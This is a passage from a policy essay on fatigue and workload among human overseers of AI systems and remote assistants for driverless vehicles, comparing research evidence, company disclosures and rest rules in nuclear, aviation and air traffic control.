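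The error figures rely on workers' own reports. If these workers resemble Van Dongen's volunteers, they may underestimate how much their work has suffered. But exhausted people may be more likely to remember their mistakes. The Decoder also notes that BCG advises companies on AI projects.

The survey gives little support for limiting hours specifically. The strain it describes came from overseeing too much at once, and workers' perceived productivity peaked at three simultaneous AI tools. These findings may not carry over to official overseers, because most of the workers surveyed were presumably using AI for their own work. An official overseer might have a narrower task and more training, or a much longer queue.

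Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if every extra case makes a reviewer less reliable. The model uses 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as deleting files or publishing code. An automated filter scores the risk of each action, lets the low-scoring ones through and escalates the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C cases. After that, reliability r falls as the number of reviews ℓ increases:

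r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per case until it reaches 20% after 65 cases. If the filter escalates all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it escalates only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, even though the filter makes mistakes of its own. With a capacity of 50, escalating 72% of the actions works best, reducing the share of dangerous ones that get through from 39% to 22%.

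As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no people took part. The two-point loss per case is also an assumption. The model is useful because it shows how a law that only required more human review could backfire if reviewers do tire this way.

The conclusion also depends on having one reviewer who never rests. If three reviewers, each with a capacity of 50, split the 125 cases evenly, none would see more than 42. In the model, all three would then stay perfectly reliable, and escalating every case would become the safest policy. The model therefore supports hiring more reviewers at least as much as escalating fewer cases.

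Field studies describe real oversight work but haven't measured whether tired people miss more errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors mostly found the work tolerable, though they also found it repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. They had to review only five conversations a week, so their experience is weak evidence about someone who reviews fifty a day.

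For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers often took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent's code was correct because it passed its tests. They presumably do this when they are alert too, because it saves time. A reviewer who misses an error late in a shift might therefore have missed it when rested, for the same reason.

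People may also try less hard when a system is usually right. The HBS AI Institute describes "Falling Asleep at the Wheel", a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied how recruiters responded to better AI assistance. The institute warns that the joint performance of people and AI may not improve in step with the AI's accuracy. The experiment was about effort, not sleep, so more rest would not necessarily lead recruiters to check a system they already trust.

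Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseers gradually lose the skills they need because they no longer practise the task. This would take months, and a day off would not reverse it. They recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. Rotation could help with both boredom and lost skill if overseers spend part of their time doing the underlying work. The training seems less promising, because Van Dongen's volunteers judged their own condition badly.

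In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, testers refused less often late in a session. This remains the closest test of time on task with AI, but Anthropic did not vary how much the testers had slept. Turan says he knows of no study that has fitted a fatigue curve to people who review agents' actions.

### Whether the findings apply to someone reviewing loan files

A bank might object that its loan reviewers are too different from pilots and drivers to compare. A loan reviewer who loses attention for three seconds can read the paragraph again, while a driver could crash. She also works during the day, sleeps at home and can get up for coffee when she needs to.

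The objection is valid for much of the laboratory evidence. Attention lapses and comparisons with drunk driving are a poor guide to how many bad loan decisions a daytime reviewer will approve, and so are factory injury rates. A legislator who used them to set a maximum shift for loan reviewers would have little reason to think the limit was right.

But the bank's reviewer can reread a paragraph only if she has time. If she must finish 80 files a day, every pause leaves less time for the other files, and she may start to skim. She also gets less feedback than a driver, who usually finds out immediately after drifting out of the lane. If she wrongly confirms a refusal, she may never hear about it, so she could work badly for weeks without finding out.

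The reassuring result from Berlin may not apply to her either. The students could check a diagnosis against a few readings in about 20 seconds, so being more careful took little extra effort. To check an AI system's summary of a loan application, a reviewer may have to read the whole file, which could take ten minutes. A tired reviewer might be unwilling or unable to make the extra effort that protected the students.

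Generative AI might make this worse. Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that generative AI's fluent and apparently self-critical explanations encourage people to relax their own judgement. Tired people may be especially receptive to a good explanation, since accepting it saves them work. But the Berlin students became more suspicious when tired, so experiments need to test this.

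Some findings about fatigue should apply to almost any overseer. Sleep loss and the body clock affect AI overseers as they do everyone else, and nothing about the work should make overseers better judges of their own fatigue. Watching an automated vehicle fleet at night is much like the monitoring tasks in which sleep loss does the most harm. Legislators have enough evidence to regulate rest and night work for such jobs, even though nobody can yet say exactly how many more errors tired overseers miss.

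For daytime file review, the evidence doesn't yet justify strict limits on shift length. The case for breaks and manageable caseloads is stronger. It rests on the factory data, workers' own accounts, and the fact that careful checking takes time.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would measure how many errors professional reviewers catch when they are rested and when they are tired. Researchers could recruit people who already review loan files or monitor vehicles, and test each person on an ordinary day shift and again after several consecutive night shifts. Half would work the night shifts first, so that practice did not distort the comparison.

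The reviewers would see real system outputs with a few planted errors, which AESIA's "forced error" mode could provide. Each planted error needs a clear right answer, because researchers can't count missed errors without agreement on what an error is. In Turan's study, three AI-simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which of the 125 actions were risky. The researchers would also have to correct every planted error before it affected a customer.

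The researchers should vary not only sleep but also caseload and the time between breaks, each separately, on both day and night shifts. Reviewers who work at night often have fewer colleagues and longer queues, so researchers who simply compared day with night could mistake overload for fatigue.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the one in Berlin. Suppose rested reviewers miss 20% of planted errors and tired reviewers miss 30%. If each person saw only one error, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the same people both rested and tired, with several errors each, would reduce that number. But reviewers who kept finding planted errors would start looking for them, so the errors would have to be rare and the study would probably have to run for weeks.

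The results would help legislators choose between rules. If reviewers missed more errors after night shifts even with a light caseload, there would be a stronger case for limiting hours and requiring minimum rest. If misses depended mainly on the number of files, limiting caseloads would help more. If rested reviewers with plenty of time missed nearly as many errors as everyone else, requiring changes to the system would help more than regulating work schedules.

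## Deciding which oversight jobs a rule should cover

Night-time monitoring calls for rest rules, while daytime file review calls for breaks and manageable caseloads. A law that applied the same rule to every overseer would therefore restrict some jobs for no good reason and miss the main problem in others. Legislators need a test for deciding whether each job needs rest rules, workload rules, both or neither.

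### Four questions about a job

1. How quickly does harm follow if the overseer misses something?
2. Can somebody reopen the case and undo the harm?
3. Does the work run at night or round the clock?
4. Would anyone else catch the error in time?

Overseers who work at night are more likely to be tired. The other answers show how likely a tired overseer's mistake is to hurt someone. Rest rules make most sense where the work runs at night and a missed error could do serious harm before anyone corrects it. A legislator could treat very long day shifts the same way.

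Workload rules should depend on who sets the pace. A reviewer with a daily quota needs more protection than one who can put a difficult file aside until tomorrow. The rules shouldn't depend on whether someone works at night, because a well-rested person can also have too many cases.

Deployers will be tempted to answer the second and fourth questions in their own favor. A right of appeal does not make a case reopenable in practice if few people use it or if appeals take a year. A second reviewer adds little if she sees the same misleading summary and has the same ten seconds. An automated check should count only if tests show that it catches the kind of error tired people make.

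The table applies the questions to three jobs.

| | Robotaxi assistant, round the clock | Reviewer of AI-screened benefit claims | Recruiter who sees AI rankings twice a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Seconds, if the vehicle follows bad advice | Days or weeks, when a payment doesn't arrive | Days, when the employer rejects an applicant |
| Reopening the case | Impossible after a crash | Possible on appeal, perhaps too late to pay the rent | Unlikely once somebody else has the job |
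| Night work | Yes | No | No |
| Another check | The vehicle's software, which can fail | The claimant, if she appeals | Usually none |
| Rules needed | Rest and workload | Breaks and workload | Neither |

The benefits reviewer is the hardest of the three to classify. An appeal can restore the money but not undo an eviction, and the claimants who most need the money may be the least able to appeal. Volume targets are a greater danger here than night shifts, as they were in the Robodebt scheme. If an agency kept paying until a second, independent reviewer had confirmed the refusal, the first reviewer's mistake would do much less damage and there would be less need for any rule.

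Two of the answers are worrying for the recruiter's job, because rejected applicants rarely learn what went wrong and nobody else is likely to check. But she reviews rankings for a few hours a week and can choose when, so if she accepts a poor one, fatigue is unlikely to be the reason.

An outsourcing company might use the same software and pay someone to check 400 ranked applications a day, and that person would need a workload rule. Both uses fall into the AI Act's high-risk category for hiring, so a rule covering every high-risk system would treat the two people alike. Coverage should depend on how the deployer has organised the job.

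### The Markey inquiry into robotaxi assistants

In remote assistance, a human assistant guides an automated vehicle from a distance while the vehicle still drives itself. In February 2026 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies that use it: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Markey (2026) asked what the assistants may do, how often they intervene, where they work, what licences they hold and how companies keep them sober. He also asked how long their shifts are and how each company manages fatigue, and he requested internal policies, such as those on the number of vehicles per assistant.

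The replies describe very different working conditions. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, assigns its assistants to 12-hour day or night shifts, four one week and three the next. This averages 42 hours a week, so a 48-hour weekly limit would not affect Aurora, but a limit on night shifts might. Aurora also trains assistants in fatigue management, lets them take time off for fatigue, and tells them to leave their workstations during breaks.

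May Mobility runs only day shifts, each with just under seven hours of active work. Assistants must take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, as well as half an hour for lunch. Before each shift, they answer a questionnaire about whether they are well rested, and a manager assesses them. The questionnaire is probably the weakest of these measures, because Van Dongen's sleep-deprived volunteers judged their own condition badly.

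Tesla's remote operators work at most five days in a row, typically with 7.5 hours in the seat. They may stop if they report symptoms of fatigue, but "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and can lead to dismissal. An operator who has already worked for an hour while tired might reasonably hesitate to report it. By contrast, May Mobility calls its removals non-disciplinary, and Aurora promises not to retaliate against people who report fatigue.

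Nuro mentions a fatigue management programme but gives no shift lengths, and Motional's letter mentions neither. All of this information comes from the companies themselves. Still, it shows that assistants at one company can work 12-hour nights while those doing much the same job at another go home at six. Under the four questions, Aurora's night staff would need rest rules, but May Mobility's assistants would not unless the company began to run its service at night.

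Waymo reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles for each assistant. This ratio doesn't show whether the workload is heavy, because the assistants wait in a general pool rather than watching particular vehicles. Each assistant answers a request, which typically takes seconds, and returns to the pool. Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often vehicles request help and how long each answer takes.

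The senator's published findings do not answer that question. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. It also reports that only Waymo uses assistants overseas, that about half of Waymo's assistants need only a local licence from outside the United States, and that communication delays vary widely between companies. None of its five findings concerns hours, fatigue or staffing, although the senator asked about all three and several companies described their shifts.

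Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey then urged federal safety officials to investigate. His office said he was also working on legislation to impose "strict guardrails" on companies' use of remote operators. A bill based only on the report's findings could regulate where assistants work and what licence they hold without addressing 12-hour night shifts.

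Requiring domestic staffing could increase night work. Markey wants all remote assistance for American vehicles to be done in the United States because he considers overseas operations less secure and more prone to delay. Waymo has two sites in Arizona and Michigan and two in the Philippines. When it is 10 pm to 6 am in Phoenix, it is 1 pm to 9 pm in Manila, so Philippine staff could cover the American night during their afternoon and evening. If Congress moved those jobs to the United States, workers there would have to do them at night. Security may still be the more important concern, but a legislator who required domestic staffing should also regulate the resulting night shifts.

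### How much the vehicle protects against a tired assistant

The companies' best argument against rest rules is that a driverless vehicle does not depend on its assistant for safety. Aurora says that a truck whose request goes unanswered carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says that its vehicles resolve most requests before an assistant replies, can reject an assistant's advice, and never rely on assistants to avoid a collision. If all of this is right, an assistant who falls asleep would delay traffic rather than cause a collision.

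However, tired people can also give wrong answers. The senator's report describes an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The vehicle's software did not catch the mistake. The report offers no evidence that the assistant was tired, and one incident cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the vehicle's own check can fail where children may be crossing the road.

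Assistants are often gates in Baum and Laux's sense because the vehicle may wait for their answer, and the main danger is that they approve too hastily. An assistant at 4 am has to understand an unfamiliar street from camera images within seconds, while a stopped car blocks traffic and perhaps more requests arrive. The software may prevent the car from driving into an object it detects, but it could be less help when the assistant misreads a sign or a police officer's instructions.

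Markey compares assistants to aircraft dispatchers, who plan flights and share responsibility for them with the captain. US airlines generally may not schedule a dispatcher for more than ten consecutive hours of duty. Waymo rejects the comparison because a dispatcher follows a flight throughout, while its assistants respond to isolated requests. This difference is a good reason to expect less of the vigilance decrement, but a weaker reason to discount sleep loss, which also makes it harder to adapt to a new situation.

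On balance, robotaxi assistants who work at night should fall within a rest rule, though the case is weaker than for remote drivers. Tesla's operators do both jobs. They normally give advice or simple commands, but as a last resort they can take control and move a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour. A sensible rule would apply the stricter standard to anyone who might have to drive during a shift, because nobody can predict when in the shift that will happen.

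### Where California drew the line

California's April 2026 rules on automated vehicles base coverage on who is driving. The testing rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* distinguish a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle information, advice or new goals.

A manufacturer that uses remote drivers must describe its "fatigue risk assessments" and how it will reduce or prevent fatigue and its effects. Remote drivers of heavy commercial vehicles (10,001 pounds or more) must also follow the hours-of-service rules that limit truckers' working time. The manufacturer must keep the drivers' logs available for inspection.

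The section on remote assistants doesn't require companies to address fatigue or limit hours. A company testing trucks in California could put an assistant on a 12-hour night shift without explaining how it manages her fatigue. If it gave her a control that let her steer, it would have to explain this and follow the limits on truckers' hours.

An earlier draft would have gone further. The California DMV's 2024 *Request for Informal Feedback on Proposed Draft Regulatory Language for Autonomous Vehicles* proposed requiring manufacturers to assess and state the maximum number of vehicles each remote driver and remote assistant could safely monitor. It would also have required remote assistants for commercial vehicles to comply with any applicable hours-of-service restrictions.

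The adopted testing rules have no such maximum. They require a manufacturer to describe how it assigns requests for assistance and how it determines the number of assistants who must be available at a given time. This approach may suit a company like Waymo better, because assistants who work from a pool have no fixed set of vehicles. But an inspector can easily check whether somebody is monitoring more vehicles than a stated maximum, while it would be harder to show that a company had too few people on duty even though it had described its process properly.

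According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department dropped a plan to issue individual permits to remote assistants after commenters said that assistants do not perform the driving task. The department added that assistants may change jobs frequently, so individual permits would burden the industry unnecessarily. This is a fair argument against permits, but it doesn't justify leaving assistants out of a fatigue duty, which would fall on the company and require no new paperwork when assistants changed jobs.

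California did adopt a staffing requirement for a different task. From July 2026, a manufacturer that applies for or renews a driverless testing permit for lighter vehicles must certify that it has an emergency telephone line for police, firefighters and other responders. The line must have enough staff to answer within 30 seconds, and they must know what is happening around the vehicle. The department specified the result it wanted and left the company to decide how many people it needs. The section on remote assistants sets no similar deadline for responding to the vehicle itself.

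The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a bill that would set requirements for remote assistants, remote drivers and local incident technicians, backed by civil penalties. Legislators could use a bill like this to extend the fatigue duty to assistants without waiting for the department to reopen its rules.

### Drones, ships and other remote operations

Other regulators face the same question as automation moves people out of the vehicle. They differ on whom they hold responsible, which affects whether existing rest rules still apply.

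In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108, which would permit routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would shift some responsibility from individual pilots to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft, which would largely fly themselves. The proposal would also cap the fleet size of some companies. For example, a package delivery company with the simpler of the two forms of approval could have at most 100 active aircraft. Such a cap limits the total risk, but it can't replace a staffing requirement, because a company with 100 drones could have ten coordinators on duty or only two.

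Seafarers could lose their rest protections when their jobs move ashore. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. Its members have agreed that each ship should still have a human master, who need not be on board. But the main international conventions on seafarers' rest cover people who work on board ships. A master who moved from the bridge to an office could do much the same job, at the same hours, outside those conventions. To close this gap, a code would have to expressly extend the rest rules to remote control centres.

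Germany, like California, separates driving from supervision. Its remote-driving ordinance, which took effect in December 2025 as a five-year trial, covers people who drive a vehicle from a control station. A 2021 law covers self-driving vehicles and requires a "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle remotely. A fatigue provision in the ordinance alone would therefore miss the technical supervisor, who does the human oversight that an AI oversight law is meant to cover.

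Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the company. When no one on board a vehicle is responsible for driving, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act sets no maximum hours, minimum rest or ratio of staff to vehicles. It leaves the detailed licensing requirements to regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Ministers could still require operators to have a fatigue plan and adequate staffing as a condition of their licence. This would avoid California's problem, because the licence holder is responsible for the journey whether its staff drive, advise or only watch.

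### Whether the jobs are too varied for one law

Opponents can argue that fatigue and staffing requirements do not belong in a general AI law, because the same law would cover a person who watches vehicles at 3 am and a recruiter who reviews a ranking of candidates on a Tuesday afternoon. A shift limit strict enough for the vehicle monitor would be pointless for the recruiter, and one that suited both would be too loose to protect anyone. On this view, legislators should leave fatigue to each industry's regulators, who know the work.

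The objection is right that no single maximum shift, break interval or caseload could suit all high-risk uses. But a general law can impose a duty for jobs that meet the coverage test and leave the figures to more detailed rules. EU law already has special rules for particular tasks, such as the AI Act's two-person check and the Working Time Directive's stricter limit for hazardous or straining night work.

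Leaving everything to industry regulators also leaves some jobs uncovered. Some regulators have long experience with fatigue, as the American rules for pipeline control rooms show. But California's vehicle regulator considered remote assistants at length and still adopted testing rules with no fatigue duty for them. No industry-specific fatigue rule covers people who check benefit claims. A general duty could apply except where an industry's own rules protect against fatigue at least as well.

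In the EU, however, a general rule would miss some of the jobs with the strongest case for it. The AI Act classifies safety components of cars, aircraft and marine equipment as high-risk, but it leaves most of the requirements for them to the laws on those products, and the deployer's duties in Article 26 do not apply to them directly. Rest rules added to Article 26 would cover staff in a benefits office and probably in a water company's control room, but not a robotaxi assistant whose work concerns only the vehicle's own driving system. Legislators would have to amend vehicle or transport law as well to cover that assistant.

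A test that relies on judgement also makes it easy for deployers to classify their own jobs as harmless. A legislator can limit this by listing jobs that always count, such as supervising vehicles on public roads at night, and by requiring deployers to answer the four questions in writing for the rest. Deployers would have to revise their answers whenever the job changed, for example if a robotaxi company began to run at night or a benefits agency doubled its reviewers' quotas.

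## Setting fixed limits on hours and rest

If legislators decide that a job such as supervising driverless vehicles at night needs rest rules, they can set fixed numerical limits. US regulators have done this for nuclear plants, airlines and air traffic control, and EU regulators have done it for airport security. The limits differ so much that a reactor operator could legally work a week of night shifts that would be illegal for a pilot.

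### The parts of a prescriptive rule

A daily maximum limits acute fatigue by capping the hours a person may work in any 24-hour period. A weekly maximum limits cumulative fatigue, but its effect depends on how the law defines a week. If a law caps hours at 72 per calendar week, an employer can schedule six 12-hour shifts at the end of one week and six at the start of the next, so the overseer can legally work twelve shifts in a row. A rolling maximum prevents this by applying the cap to any seven consecutive days.

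Minimum rest between duties protects time for sleep, but people also have to travel, eat and wash in that time. Someone with eight hours off who commutes for an hour each way and spends another hour on meals and washing has five hours left for sleep. A longer break, usually a day or more each week, gives people a chance to recover from several short sleeps. The experiment by Banks and colleagues suggested that one long night of sleep may not be enough.

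A night adjustment shortens the permitted shift, or lengthens the rest before or after it, when the work falls during hours when the body clock favours sleep. Breaks within a shift help with the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over long periods of monitoring.

Most rules also need an emergency exception, because sending a tired person home can be more dangerous than keeping her at work. Drafters have to define "emergency" narrowly, or an employer with too few staff could use the exception routinely.

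### Four sets of limits

The table compares the main limits in the four industries.

| | US nuclear plants | US airline pilots | US air traffic controllers | EU airport X-ray screeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily maximum | 16 hours in any 24; 26 in any 48 | 9 to 14 hours of flight duty, depending on start time and number of flights | 10 hours in 24, unless they have had 8 hours' rest | General working-time law |
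| Weekly maximum | 72 hours in any 7 days, plus minimum days off or a 54-hour average | 60 hours of flight duty in any 7 days | No single figure, but limits on consecutive overtime | General working-time law |
| Rest between duties | 10 hours, or 8 for some schedule changes | 10 hours, with a chance to sleep for 8 | 10 hours | General working-time law |
| Long break | 34 hours in any 9 days | 30 hours in any 7 days | 24 hours in any 7 days | General working-time law |
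| Night adjustment | None | Shorter duty, and normally no more than three nights in a row | 12 hours off after a midnight shift | General working-time law |
| Breaks within a shift | None required | None required on ordinary flights | Recuperative breaks | After about 20 minutes of continuous image review |
| Exceptions | Individual waivers; declared emergencies | Up to two extra hours for unforeseen problems; emergencies | Emergencies | The limit applies "normally" |

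The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its limits in Part 26 of its regulations, and eCFR's *Work hours* gives the current text. Breaks during a shift count as work unless the person has a real opportunity to nap, but a plant may exclude shift handover time. Operators on 12-hour shifts must average at least two and a half days off a week over a cycle of up to six weeks. Alternatively, the plant can limit each person's average to 54 hours a week, also over up to six weeks.

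The weekly average dates from 2011. The NRC (2011) explained that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, considered the days-off rules too complex and inflexible and had asked for an average over a calendar quarter. That would have let a plant schedule nine 72-hour weeks out of 13, as long as the other four were light. With the average taken over six weeks, a plant can schedule only four 72-hour weeks in that period.

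Under eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions*, a plant can waive the limits for an individual only if a senior manager determines that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a safety problem, or to keep the site secure. A trained supervisor must also assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The supervisor considers the person's last 14 days of work, the time of day and the risk of a mistake, and the plant records the reasons for the waiver. Every year, the plant must also review hours and waivers to check whether it has enough staff. An AI deployer that had to follow the same procedure would find it harder to treat a permanent shortage of reviewers as a series of unexpected events.

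Pilots' duty limits are stricter at night, unlike the limits in Part 26. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* limits the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for a flight until the aircraft parks after the last one. A pilot in an ordinary two-person crew who makes one or two flights may be on duty for 14 hours after an 8 am start, but only nine after a 2 am start. The limit usually falls as the number of flights rises, so the table also makes some allowance for workload.

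The rest of Part 117, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements*, limits pilots to 60 hours of flight duty in any seven days. They may normally work no more than three duties in a row that overlap the hours between 2 am and 6 am, or five if they can rest for at least two hours during each. They must have ten hours off between duties, and the law firm Hogan Lovells explains that this time must include an opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep.

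Pilots have no comparable right to stop work for a meal. In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed that its duty and rest rules override state laws on meal and rest breaks for flight crews. According to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes Rule to Preempt State Meal and Rest Break Laws*, the agency argues that crew members must stay available for safety tasks throughout a flight. An AI overseer who works alone may be in the same position, but her employer can hire a second person to take over. Without one, a legal right to a break could leave nobody watching the system.

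EU aviation security rules say that screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time. They can then do another job, such as searching bags, before returning to the screen. Of the limits in the table, this one most directly addresses sustained attention, and it could also suit people who review a stream of AI alerts. But it doesn't account for how long screeners have been at work or how well they slept.

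### Controllers and the twelve-hour rest

Rules for air traffic controllers have changed the most in recent years. Before 2024, an FAA order required only eight hours off between shifts, or nine before a day shift. After a series of near collisions on runways, the agency asked an expert panel to study controller fatigue. CNN's *FAA to increase time off between air traffic controller shifts* (2024) reports that FAA head Mike Whitaker responded to the panel in April 2024 by announcing ten hours off between shifts and twelve before a midnight shift.

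The panel had also found breaches of the old rule. AirlineGeeks' *FAA To Require More Rest Time for Air Traffic Controllers* (2024) reports that 442 shifts in the first ten weeks of 2024 began after less than eight hours off. An earlier audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, *FAA Air Traffic Controller Scheduling Practices* (2013), found that employees could bypass the timekeeping system's warning of a violation without a supervisor's approval.

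Two weeks after the April announcement, the FAA (2024) put the change on hold while it negotiated with the controllers' union, NATCA. In July, the two sides agreed to require ten hours off between shifts and twelve before and after a midnight shift (NATCA, 2024). They later suspended the twelve-hour requirement before a midnight shift for 2026, and FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) requires only ten hours off before one until 31 December of that year.

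According to NATCA's *2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025), the reason was that facilities with midnight shifts were so short of staff that the longer rest strained their schedules. The FAA said in a statement quoted in FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers* that ten hours matched industry standards and would give it more flexibility on busy evenings.

Requiring twelve hours off between shifts instead of ten makes a large difference before a night shift. With ten hours off, a controller can work from 5 am to 1 pm and return at 11 pm for an eight-hour night shift. If she gets up at 4 am and cannot sleep in the afternoon, she will have been awake for 27 hours when the night shift ends. With twelve hours off, the earlier shift would have to end by 11 am, which would give her more time to sleep, though still in daylight. Robards, writing for the American Academy of Sleep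 Medicine, says the panel's priorities included ending the "2-2-1" schedule, in which controllers work two evening shifts, two day shifts and a midnight shift, starting earlier as the week goes on.

Naps could reduce the harm. The FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), a notice in force since August 2026, describes an agreed policy of letting controllers nap during recuperative breaks if staffing and workload permit, though not in the area where they control aircraft. The staffing condition weakens the policy, since controllers at understaffed facilities probably need naps most.

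### How accidents and campaigns produced the limits

In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The captain had slept in an airport crew room the night before, and the first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle to get to work. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the captain's wrong response to a stall warning caused the crash. The Board thought fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but could not determine how much this contributed to the crash.

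The FAA had proposed stricter limits in 1995 but never adopted them. After the crash, the victims' families campaigned for new safety rules, and in 2010 Congress ordered the agency to write some. The resulting rule, Part 117, took effect in January 2014 but did not cover cargo airlines. The crash gave an old proposal enough support to become law, but it is weaker evidence that any particular number of hours is right. Both pilots had been off duty before they reported for work, and a longer rest period would not have provided either of them with a place to sleep near the airport.

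Binding limits on nuclear workers' hours also took decades. In the early 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended that they work no more than 16 hours in any 24, 24 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. In 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Barry Quigley, a nuclear plant worker, petitioned for binding limits in 1999, and the agency adopted them in 2008. The binding rule allows 26 hours in any 48, two more than the earlier guidance.

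The NRC also narrowed the rule's coverage while developing it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that the final rule excluded engineers because colleagues check their calculations before anyone relies on them. The agency concentrated on operators, maintenance workers and security staff, whose mistakes could do harm more directly. A similar question for AI oversight is whether someone else would catch an overseer's error in time.

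### What the nuclear regulator plans to change

A May 2025 executive order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. The agency has so far kept its main limits on work hours. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed three changes to fatigue management at existing plants. One would let supervisors assess tired workers by video if a trained person were in the room with them. Another would end the annual fatigue reports that plants send the agency, though plants would keep the records for inspectors. The agency says that plants have reported few waivers, and fewer over time, which it takes as a sign that the limits work. The decline shows that plants can operate within the limits, but not whether their workers are alert.

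The remaining change is a new exception for "sequestration events", when staff must stay at the plant because of something like a storm or a public health emergency. For up to 60 days, a plant could use alternative limits like those the agency allowed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those limits were much looser, allowing up to 86 hours of work in any seven days and up to 14 consecutive days of 12-hour shifts.

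Changes for new reactors could go further. In May 2026 the agency proposed separate rules for microreactors and other designs that pose little risk to the public, many of which would have few staff and extensive automation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, owners could choose the traditional rules or a less prescriptive programme. They could also design their own programme if the reactor would keep radiation doses below a set limit after an accident without operator action, or if no credible human error could push doses above that limit.

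The agency would therefore relax its rules where a tired person could do little harm, not simply because a plant was highly automated. An AI law could use the same principle, but deployers would have to show that their systems were safe without the overseer, and few could produce evidence comparable to a reactor's accident analysis. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 1 December 2026 for the final microreactor rule and 11 January 2027 for the final rule on existing plants.

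### Six nights in a row, then seven

Suppose the deployer from the opening example has a team that monitors an AI system around the clock. Its overseer works from 7 pm to 7 am for six nights, then has one night off. Part 26 does not apply to her, but a legislator might copy it. The table compares her schedule, with and without a seventh night of work, to Part 26 and the EU's Working Time Directive.

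| Limit | Six nights (72 hours) | Seven nights (84 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Part 26: 16 hours in any 24 | Complies, with 12 | Complies, with 12 |
| Part 26: 26 hours in any 48 | Complies, with 24 | Complies, with 24 |
| Part 26: 72 hours in any 7 days | Complies, with nothing to spare | Breaks the limit by 12 hours |
| Part 26: 10 hours between shifts | Complies, with 12 | Complies, with 12 |
| Part 26: 34-hour break in any 9 days | Complies, with 36 | Breaks the limit if every 216-hour window counts |
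| Part 26: 54-hour average over six weeks | Complies if the other five weeks average 50.4 hours or less | Complies if the other five weeks average 48 hours or less |
| EU: 11 hours' daily rest | Complies, with 12 | Complies, with 12 |
| EU: 35 hours' rest in each seven-day period | Complies, with 36 | Depends on when the seven-day periods begin |
| EU: 48-hour average, normally over up to four months | Complies if other weeks are short enough | Complies if other weeks are shorter still |
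| EU: eight-hour average for ordinary night work | Can comply if later shifts bring the average down | Can comply if later shifts bring the average down |
| EU: eight hours in any 24 for hazardous or straining night work | Breaks the limit | Breaks the limit |

The six-night week meets every numerical limit in Part 26 if the deployer gives her enough time off afterwards. She could not work it every week, because she would then average 72 hours a week. If the deployer counted days off instead of averaging hours, she would need at least 14 more days off in the other five weeks. She might also be at work for longer than the table shows, because half an hour of handover each night would add three hours to her week that Part 26 would not count.

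Part 26 also requires plants, more generally, to schedule work with the aim of preventing impairment from the length, frequency and order of shifts. An inspector could argue that scheduling six consecutive nights breaches this duty even though the total hours are legal. But the deployer would reply that it had kept to the 72-hour limit, and it would be hard to explain why the regulator had chosen that limit if it was unsafe.

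Adding a seventh night clearly violates the 72-hour limit, and it might also violate the 34-hour break requirement. Seven 12-hour nights take 156 hours from the start of the first shift to the end of the last. A nine-day (216-hour) window centred on these shifts leaves only 30 hours on each side, too few for the required break. The NRC's list of questions on the rule includes whether plants must check every 216-hour window. If they needed to check only calendar days, the roster could meet the break requirement.

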